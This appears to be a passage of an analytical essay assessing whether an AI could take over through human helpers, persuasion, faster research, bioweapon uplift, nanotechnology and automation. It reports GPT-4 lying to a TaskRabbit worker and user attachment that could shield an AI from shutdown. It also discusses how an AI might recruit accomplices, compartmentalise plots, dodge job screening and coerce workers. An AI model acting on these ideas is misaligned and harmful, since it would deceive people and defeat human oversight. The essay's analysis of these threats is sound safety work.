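For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 jobs publicly visible two weeks after the launch. The jobs offered 12,049 places, of which only 0.8 per cent had been filled. The median pay was $25, and workers could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs remotely. A reporter who looked for work on the site for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Eight months later, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) still described the site's success as symbolic.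 One worker had stood in central Budapest with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them.

It is also unclear how many of the customers were AIs. About a third of the 303 jobs came through channels built for software. One was a delivery to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, and another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." A person could have written either request or told an agent to write it. heise online's *Rent a human* notes that people post requests as well as agents, and that some nonsensical requests are probably meant to add to the hype. The company's account on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions an AI-managed laundromat, but describes it as an experiment to learn how agents hire workers and spend money.

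The legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that an agent that hires people gains all the physical capabilities a person has. But the agent has to judge the work from a message or a photograph. RentAHuman holds the payment until the job is finished, but somebody still has to decide whether it is. A worker could send an old picture, or one that another AI made. The agent could hire a second person to check on the first, but that would add delay and another witness. Workers have reasons for distrust too. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a job and never heard back or got paid.

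Identity checks offer limited protection here. The site's records labelled 300 of the 303 jobs as coming from a human, including every job that arrived through a software channel, so workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them. Workers receive cryptocurrency, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, so the customer may not need a bank account. Banks and sellers of dangerous goods check their customers more carefully, but the account holder they check may be taking instructions from someone else. These controls work best on large payments and licensed goods, and are very unlikely to stop a $25 errand.

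Many people are also used to taking instructions from software. Couriers and drivers accept jobs from an app without meeting a manager, and most would not notice if an AI started choosing the jobs. An AI that already ran a company's logistics could direct these workers without having to persuade anyone.

### Help under deception

The best-known early case of an AI deceiving a worker dates from 2023, when researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-4 had it ask a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve one of the visual puzzles that keep bots out of websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model came up with the lie itself, but the researchers had directed it to TaskRabbit and operated the website for it.

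People can also act on false information that nobody intended as a trick. In 2024, a crowd in Dublin believed an event listing written with AI and gathered for a Halloween parade that did not exist. A website run by people had published the listing, and the AI had not planned to draw a crowd.

There is better evidence that AI can mislead people when someone tells it to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. But a later correction reversed the effect, and the misled participants hardly changed what they wrote in mock social media posts, so they were readier to believe the theory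 than to spread it. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Such refusals help guard against people who misuse AI, but they would not stop a model that deceived people for its own reasons.

People can be deceived into doing far worse things than solving a puzzle. In February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they had thought it was a prank for a television show. Malaysian prosecutors later dropped the murder charges, and one of the women pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. If the women were telling the truth, they carried out a killing without knowing it. But the North Korean agents behind the attack had recruited them in person, rehearsed with them and supplied the poison. To copy this attack, an AI would need knowing helpers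 as well as deceived ones.

### Help from attachment or belief

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the protests surprised some of the company's researchers. Nobody had designed GPT-4o to gather supporters, but it had agreed with people and praised them, and some had come to depend on it.

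The episode is good evidence that users will pressure a company to keep an AI running, which would help a system that was trying to avoid shutdown. It is much weaker evidence that they would do anything dangerous for it, since customers often complain when a company withdraws a product they like. The protests also did not save the model permanently, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

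AI agents have also invited people to an event directly. In June 2025, agents in a public experiment called AI Village planned a storytelling evening in a San Francisco park, and about two dozen people came. The experiment's human organisers had given the agents computers and the goal of sharing a story with 100 people in person. The guests knew that AIs had invited them, and many probably came for that reason.

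Attachment to a chatbot has played a part in at least one serious crime. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him when he said he was an assassin. But he had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family before he began talking to the chatbot, so it reinforced a plan he already had.

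### What AI can do when it tries to persuade

In all these cases, people chose to go to the AI or to something it had written. Experiments test what happens when an AI tries to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison with skilled humans, analysed almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the tests, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about a quarter of an hour, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The shifts below are relative to those of people who chatted about something unpolitical.

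| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, some of it practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
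| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It sent almost 300 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

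In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence. The AI increased it by 21 pence.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people to sign a real petition. To sign, participants had to give their name and email address on a separate website. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

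These participants had agreed to a conversation for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during more ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign moved opinion on giving everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

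The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added economic news to encourage it. But lack of exposure explains only part of why the covert chatbot had less effect than the open conversation. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for exposure, its effect was still only about a fifth as large. Some users also became suspicious. On average, users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

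### Why a donation says little about an accomplice

Someone who gives away 21 pence of a bonus risks nothing and has nothing to hide, while an accomplice to a crime risks prison. None of the experiments measured how quickly an AI's influence falls as helping becomes riskier, so the donation results don't show whether an AI could persuade people to help with a crime.

Agreement is not a good guide to action either. In the petition experiments, how far an approach changed people's attitudes did not correlate with how many signatures it won. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of eight approaches for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to find people who already agree with it than to try to convert others. But few people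 want AI to overthrow humanity, so it would again have to rely on deception, presenting the project as something else.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new donation. A conspirator has to stay convinced for as long as the plot lasts. Regular conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

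The experiments could also understate the danger. A researcher cannot ethically bribe or threaten participants, or spend a year befriending a lonely one. Average effects also matter less to someone recruiting for a plot, who might need only a few people, than to a politician. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one American campaign targeted replied to its chatbots, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is a poor result for a campaign, but at the same rates a chatbot that contacted a million people would find between 1,700 and 3,400 willing to talk for that long.

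An AI that tries to recruit accomplices risks being reported by the people it asks. Suppose one person in 100,000 would knowingly help with a serious crime, and one in 1,000 would report the request. A million open requests would then produce 10 accomplices and 1,000 reports. These figures are invented, but the AI fails unless it can tell likely accomplices from likely reporters before it asks. An AI that had read someone's private conversations for a year would be better able to do this than one that messaged strangers.

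Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional, giving more weight to its limited real-world effects than to the experiments. That is a reasonable estimate for mass persuasion. Recruiting a few people in private would leave much less trace in elections or on social media, so the limited visible effects are weaker evidence that AI can't do it.

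### Secrets and divided work

Even willing accomplices can give a plot away. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so in a year, three people have about an 86 per cent chance of keeping the secret for the year. The chance falls to 36 per cent for twenty people and below 1 per cent for a hundred. Lee's claim is therefore well supported for large conspiracies, but not for very small ones.

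An organisation can keep a large project secret by telling most of its workers very little. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, tens of thousands of people worked on enriching uranium during the Second World War, and most of them learned that it was for a bomb only when the United States used one. Lee cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that a weapon needs a large workforce, but it also shows that most of the workforce need not know about the weapon. But the project had advantages that an AI in hiding would lack, and Soviet spies learned about the bomb anyway. Armed guards protected the sites, the government could censor mail and newspapers, and workers could attribute the secrecy to the war.

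Keeping workers ignorant also makes them worse at their jobs. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group at Los Alamos who didn't know what their calculations were for finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, partly because they began inventing better methods. Workers who don't know what a part is for can't notice that it is the wrong part, so whoever is in charge has to catch the mistake. An AI in charge would have to rely on what the workers chose to report.

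An AI would have an advantage over a human organiser because it could keep the whole plan to itself. Whoever assembled the parts might still guess their purpose, though.

Websites and suppliers can also look for suspicious jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the 303 RentAHuman jobs. The rules flagged 52 jobs, only one of them a false alarm. The site had no such screening at the time. Such rules catch a job that looks suspicious by itself. If each job looks innocent but the jobs together serve a harmful purpose, somebody has to compare orders from different customers and sellers to notice, and a single website or shop can see only its own orders.

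## Whether reasoning can replace physical experiments

Even with helpers, an AI needs a plan that works. If the plan depends on a new machine, drug or weapon, somebody has to find out whether the design is right, usually by building it, watching it fail and changing it. Lee expects this trial and error to slow an AI down much as it slows human engineers, whereas Bostrom expects a better designer to skip most of it.

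### Getting a design right the first time

Suppose a new device will work only if 50 assumptions about its parts are correct, and the designer has a 98 per cent chance of being right about each. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the first prototype will probably fail. A designer with a 99.9 per cent chance on each assumption would succeed the first time about 95 per cent of the time. On these numbers, Bostrom is right that a better designer could avoid most of the trials without being perfect. But the designer also has to know things that perhaps nobody has measured. The laws of physics determine in principle how any material will behave, but practical calculations use approximations that somebody has to check against measurements.

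Simulation works well where there are plenty of measurements to check it against. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and maintains its arsenal with computer simulations and smaller experiments. Those simulations draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and the weapon designs had already worked. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program can predict protein shapes in minutes, where laboratory work often took researchers months or years. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that researchers had worked out by experiment.

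An AI trained on scientific papers would learn many such results, though not the secret ones. The results it learned would help it much less with a device unlike any that people have tested.

Living cells are still hard to simulate. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, runs a yearly contest for computer models that predict how cells respond to changes. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven entries that year all used real experiments to find their answers. The leading teams evidently did not think they had a good enough simulation, though one contest can't show that such a simulation is impossible.

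### How much faster thinking could speed up a project

Suppose physical waiting takes up 30 per cent of a project's time, while cells grow, parts arrive or a test runs. Reading, designing and analysing take up the other 70 per cent. If an AI does that thinking s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/s)

If experiments take 30% of a project's time and thinking takes 70%, an AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the total to 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original, so the project goes 2.7 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the 0.3 for experiments, which limits the speed-up to 3.3 times. If the AI thinks ten times faster and also needs only half the experiments, the time falls to 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22 of the original, a speed-up of about 4.5 times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors will help.

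| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Instant thinking | Thinking 10 times faster, with half the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | No limit | 10 times |
| 5 per cent | 6.9 | 20 | 8.3 |
| 30 per cent | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 70 per cent | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 90 per cent | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

In a field where most of the time is spent waiting for results, running fewer experiments saves much more time than thinking faster. So a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, as in Lee's example, would gain little in such a field unless they also chose better experiments.

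The formula leaves out parallel experiments. At one a day, Edison's 1,600 filament materials would have taken more than four years to test. Testing 16 at a time would have cut that to 100 days without any better reasoning, and also having a theory that ruled out nine in ten materials would have cut it to 10 days. But parallel tests need more equipment and helpers, which makes a secret project easier to notice. They also don't help when the design of each test depends on the previous result.

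The formula also simplifies by counting thinking and waiting separately. When researchers plan the next experiment while the current one runs, as they often do, faster thinking saves less time than the formula implies. But some waiting results from poor thinking. A team that spends a month on an experiment with the wrong material has to wait another month for the right one, and a better reasoner would have avoided the first month's wait.

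If an AI needs a weapon that would take people ten years to develop, a speed-up of 3.3 times would let it finish in about three years. That is too slow for a takeover within weeks, but still well ahead of any rival working at human speed.

### Mathematics and biology

Mathematicians do not have to wait for physical experiments, and in 2026 AI settled several of their most famous problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of spaces (*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, GeekRadar, December 2026). Computers checked the central proofs in both cases.

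Mistakes in mathematics are also easy to undo. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). A biologist who discovers a comparable error may have to repeat months of work. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program can generate huge numbers of candidate proofs and check each at almost no cost, whereas a biomedical test is slow and expensive and often gives only part of the answer.

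In a discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026, about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reported that nobody yet knew what the system did. Comparing its DNA with that of known systems can suggest a function, but confirming it requires laboratory tests, which are slower than the search. The databases also exist only because laboratories spent decades reading DNA from living things.

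It is also unclear how much of the discovery was the agents' own. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The New York Times (September 2026) in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

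Scientists' accounts suggest that testing is becoming the bottleneck. For *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports on the same research in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* and notes that AI is not helping as much in the laboratory.

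A longer backlog of untested ideas can still be useful. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will do better with the best ten out of a hundred than with the best ten out of twenty, if someone can tell which are best. If AI systems could reliably pick the best ideas, they would reduce the number of failed experiments as well as the time people spend thinking.

### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories could also shorten the physical part of research, because robots can work through the night. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders to make new materials, had produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The lab's software had misinterpreted the results of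 the experiments.

AI agents have improved since then, but interpreting results is still difficult. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks with raw data from wet labs, where people work with biological samples. OpenAI built the benchmark because everyday results include failed experiments and ambiguous images, which rarely appear in published papers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models still fall short on some of this work.

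Choosing the next experiment may be harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but lacked a sense of which facts mattered.

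An AI would need this skill to do with a few trials what takes people many, so the low scores count against Bostrom's view for current systems. But the test is small, and each agent tried each task only once. The graders also compared its answers with what the laboratory had decided, so an agent with a better idea than the human scientists would have lost marks. *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* (TsviBT, 2026) also gives novel experiment design as an example of work that AI like today's might speed up only a little, while it might speed up some other tasks 10 or 100 times.

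Connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment is a separate problem. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes software that corrects imperfect written instructions and divides the steps between people and machines, but its developers have not yet fully validated it with real experiments. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes its work as "building blocks for autonomous wet labs", which fairly describes the current state of the field. Robots can already do many standard steps, but people still set up equipment, handle unusual samples and deal with breakdowns. An AI could also pay a commercial laboratory to run its tests, as many companies do, but it would have to wait as other customers do.

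### Tacit knowledge

Laboratory instructions have gaps, much as a recipe cannot fully describe how dough should feel when it is ready. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, defines tacit knowledge as skills and insights that people have but find difficult to document or teach. It includes judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team whose members each know a different part of the work.

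An AI might recover much of an expert's judgement by reading enough laboratory notes, but it cannot practise manual techniques for a human helper. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives this as a reason to think that AI lowers the barrier to biological weapons less than its test scores suggest, because people learn delicate procedures from a mentor at the bench. Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply that the barrier varies a great deal. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. Tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier to a project that needs only routine skills than to one that needs original research.

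### Written virology tests and laboratory trials

Biological risk is a good test of the wider dispute because researchers have measured both what AI systems know and what people can do with their help. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. In *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow reported fears that such models could help untrained people make biological weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users through making them.

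AI also helps beginners with written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to language models answered over 17 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for beginners who had only the internet. On a test of practical virology, beginners with language models scored about 28 per cent and those without scored about 5 per cent, but the two groups did about equally well on a long-form virology test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without scientific training who used AI were much more likely to write feasible laboratory instructions than those who used the internet alone.

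In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether this help carries over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which had 153 beginners. Of these, 77 could use the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. They spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus, with no human guidance apart from safety training. The models did not have their usual safety filters.

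Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The table compares the written and physical results.

| What beginners did | AI group compared with internet group | 95 per cent range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered written biology questions | 4.2 times the odds of a correct answer | 2.6 to 6.9 | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
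| Wrote feasible laboratory instructions | 4.7 times the odds of success | 2.8 to 7.9 | AISI |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 0.8 times the success rate | 0.2 to 2.6 | Hong and colleagues |
| Completed a typical laboratory task (estimate from all tasks together) | 1.4 times the success rate | 0.7 to 2.6 | Hong and colleagues |

The odds in the first two rows make the results look larger than success rates would, but AI still clearly helped much more on paper than in the laboratory. The ranges in the last two rows are wide because so few people succeeded, and they include both no benefit and a benefit of two and a half times. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

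There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, but people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show how a step is done.

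The result surprised most specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and the median forecast for the AI group was 27 per cent. The virologists among them expected 40 per cent, perhaps because they work in laboratories every day and have forgotten how hard it was to start.

### Where the beginners went wrong

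*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 paper by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, found that a lack of manual skill only partly explained the beginners' failures. The paper re-examined the records of one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely at a computer. Sixty members of the AI group began the task. The original analysis credited 56 of them with the right materials because their orders had included the right ones among others, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded.

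So 31 of the 60 went wrong before their manual skill could decide the result, and the language models had often given them bad advice. If all 60 had made workable choices and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. But it shows that mistakes in reasoning can be part of what looks like a physical obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

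### Experts and newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. METR points out that four new leading models came out during the trial, and proposes running such trials about twice a year. In AISI's internal studies, beginners with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This conflicts with Hong and colleagues' finding that heavier use made no difference, but AISI did not publish success rates, so it is hard to know how much weight to give its result.

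Forecasters expect slow progress. After Parry and colleagues told them the result, they predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. Their earlier forecasts were far too high, and they may now have overcorrected. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent, rising to 0.7 per cent if AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent.

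A trial of beginners also cannot measure how much AI helps experts, who already have the manual skills. An expert can recognise bad advice, ask a better question and ignore what doesn't fit, so the same model may be more useful to them. Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses. A trial with experts would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define. But it would be more relevant to an AI that could hire or deceive professionals, which would have no reason to choose beginners.

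Other features of the trial made it easier than the real task. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks, and its members would not have to work alone. The trial lowers the estimate of what an untrained person could have done with AI in mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about trained people or current models.

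### Molecular nanotechnology

Some takeover scenarios rely on assemblers, microscopic robots that would build objects atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed them in *Engines of Creation* (1986), but nobody has built one. An AI with working assemblers would need few human helpers or factories, which is why Yudkowsky's example of the AI that orders DNA by post ends with the AI obtaining assemblers.

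The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that a robot's fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers, because they could hold reactive molecules in position. He cited the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells, as proof that molecular machines can work. Smalley answered that such machines depend on water and can make only a limited range of materials. The physicist Richard Jones later argued that rigid machines would work badly at this scale because molecules constantly jostle and surfaces stick together, whereas the soft machines in living cells make use of both effects. Drexler's supporters reply that stiff parts in a vacuum would avoid much of the problem.

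In 2006 the US National Academies reviewed the idea of molecular assemblers and concluded that how well they could eventually work "cannot be reliably predicted". Lee quotes the review in Understanding AI and reports no meaningful progress in the years that followed. He expects the first assemblers, if they are possible, to require large laboratories and many engineers, since a computer chip factory already costs billions of dollars.

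The ribosome shows that some molecular machines are possible, but not that Drexler's are. A superintelligence might predict the speed and error rate of Drexler's machines better than the reviewers could. However, the field has very few measurements to check those predictions against, so the AI would have trouble knowing whether 98 per cent of its assumptions were right or 99.9 per cent. The argument that an AI could succeed with almost no experiments is weakest for these machines, and a takeover scenario that needs assemblers to work on the first attempt is much less plausible than one that uses existing laboratories and equipment.

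## Whether an AI could do without human workers

An AI that took control of a country would still need someone or something to run the power stations and replace broken servers. Claim C is that a lasting takeover requires control of this physical production. An AI could get that control by keeping people at work or by replacing them with robots. It would have to replace all human workers only if it wanted to kill everyone or if people refused to work for it.

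### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether AI could kill every human. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They did not ask whether an AI would try. Vermeer described the results in Scientific American in 2025.

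| Route | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Would probably not cause extinction | Even all 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs |
| Pathogens | A plausible threat | A combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100 per cent lethal, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
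| Climate change | Possible, but not with carbon dioxide | A few hundred megatonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, if the AI could hide their production from international monitors |

The team therefore could not rule out two of the three routes, though it thought both would be extremely difficult. Killing the last survivors is much harder than killing most people. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, the disease would have to kill about 99.99995 per cent.

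This is why the ability to operate without people is one of the four things the team thinks an AI would need. The other three are the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, and human help with concealment. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail.

A war that used every nuclear weapon on Earth would still be a catastrophe. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to the RAND study, AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

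### A takeover that leaves people alive

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about human extinction, replied that an AI would probably take control first. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The group's example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million people that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

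If this is right, an AI doesn't need to be able to survive without people when it takes over. It could spend decades having people build the machines that would replace them. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI must meet all four of RAND's requirements at once.

The Dutch example is weaker evidence that a takeover would be easy. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their towns. An AI without soldiers or robots would need another way to convince people that resistance was hopeless.

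The Observatory also objected that RAND had considered only three methods and that a superintelligence might choose another. That is possible, but the possibility is not evidence that a better method exists.

### Whether people would keep working

An AI that already had control would need less from most people than a conspirator needs from accomplices, who have to commit crimes and keep secrets. A power-station engineer, for example, would only have to turn up for work as usual. If the AI ruled through an existing government or company, wages, managers and most laws could stay the same, and many workers might not know that an AI was giving the orders.

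The German occupation of the Netherlands is more useful evidence. After the surrender, most Dutch civil servants, police officers and railway workers stayed in their jobs. In September 1944, the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike, and about 30,000 workers walked out. The Germans brought in their own railway staff to keep military trains running. People will evidently work for a hostile ruler for years, but they can also strike. An AI that depended entirely on human workers would have no staff of its own to replace them.

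Workers striking against an AI could cut off the electricity to data centres while leaving hospitals and homes connected. The AI would have to guard those sites, and without robots the guards would be people too. It might prevent strikes by paying workers well, reading their messages or threatening their families. Human dictators have stayed in power for decades by such methods, with much less ability to watch everyone than an AI would have. So an AI could control production without robots, but it would have to keep enough people obedient for as long as it wanted to rule.

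### How long the servers would last

Lee's point about repair crews would apply if nobody was left to do the work, but some equipment would fail much sooner than the rest. Most large power grids would probably fail within days, because gas and coal power stations need constant deliveries of fuel and grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance.

Computer chips would last longer if they had power. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of the chips a year, and at that rate half would still have worked after seven years. Restarting a machine fixes many faults, so the chips might last longer. But cooling pumps and network equipment also break, and software can't install replacements.

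An AI might survive for years on a few hundred chips, a solar farm and some batteries, but it would need far more equipment to rule the world or hunt down survivors. Even the small system would eventually need new chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people and relies on thousands of suppliers. To do without people permanently, an AI would have to automate most of the work done by TSMC and its suppliers, as well as repairs.

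### What robots could do in 2026

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, robots succeed 89.4 per cent of the time on a simulated test of handling objects but at only 12 per cent of "real household tasks". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* identifies the household test as BEHAVIOR-1K, which has 1,000 realistic activities. That test also runs in a simulator, so the gap does not show how much worse robots do on real hardware. The gap more likely arises because household jobs have many more steps, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Repairing a power station is more like those jobs than like picking up a block.

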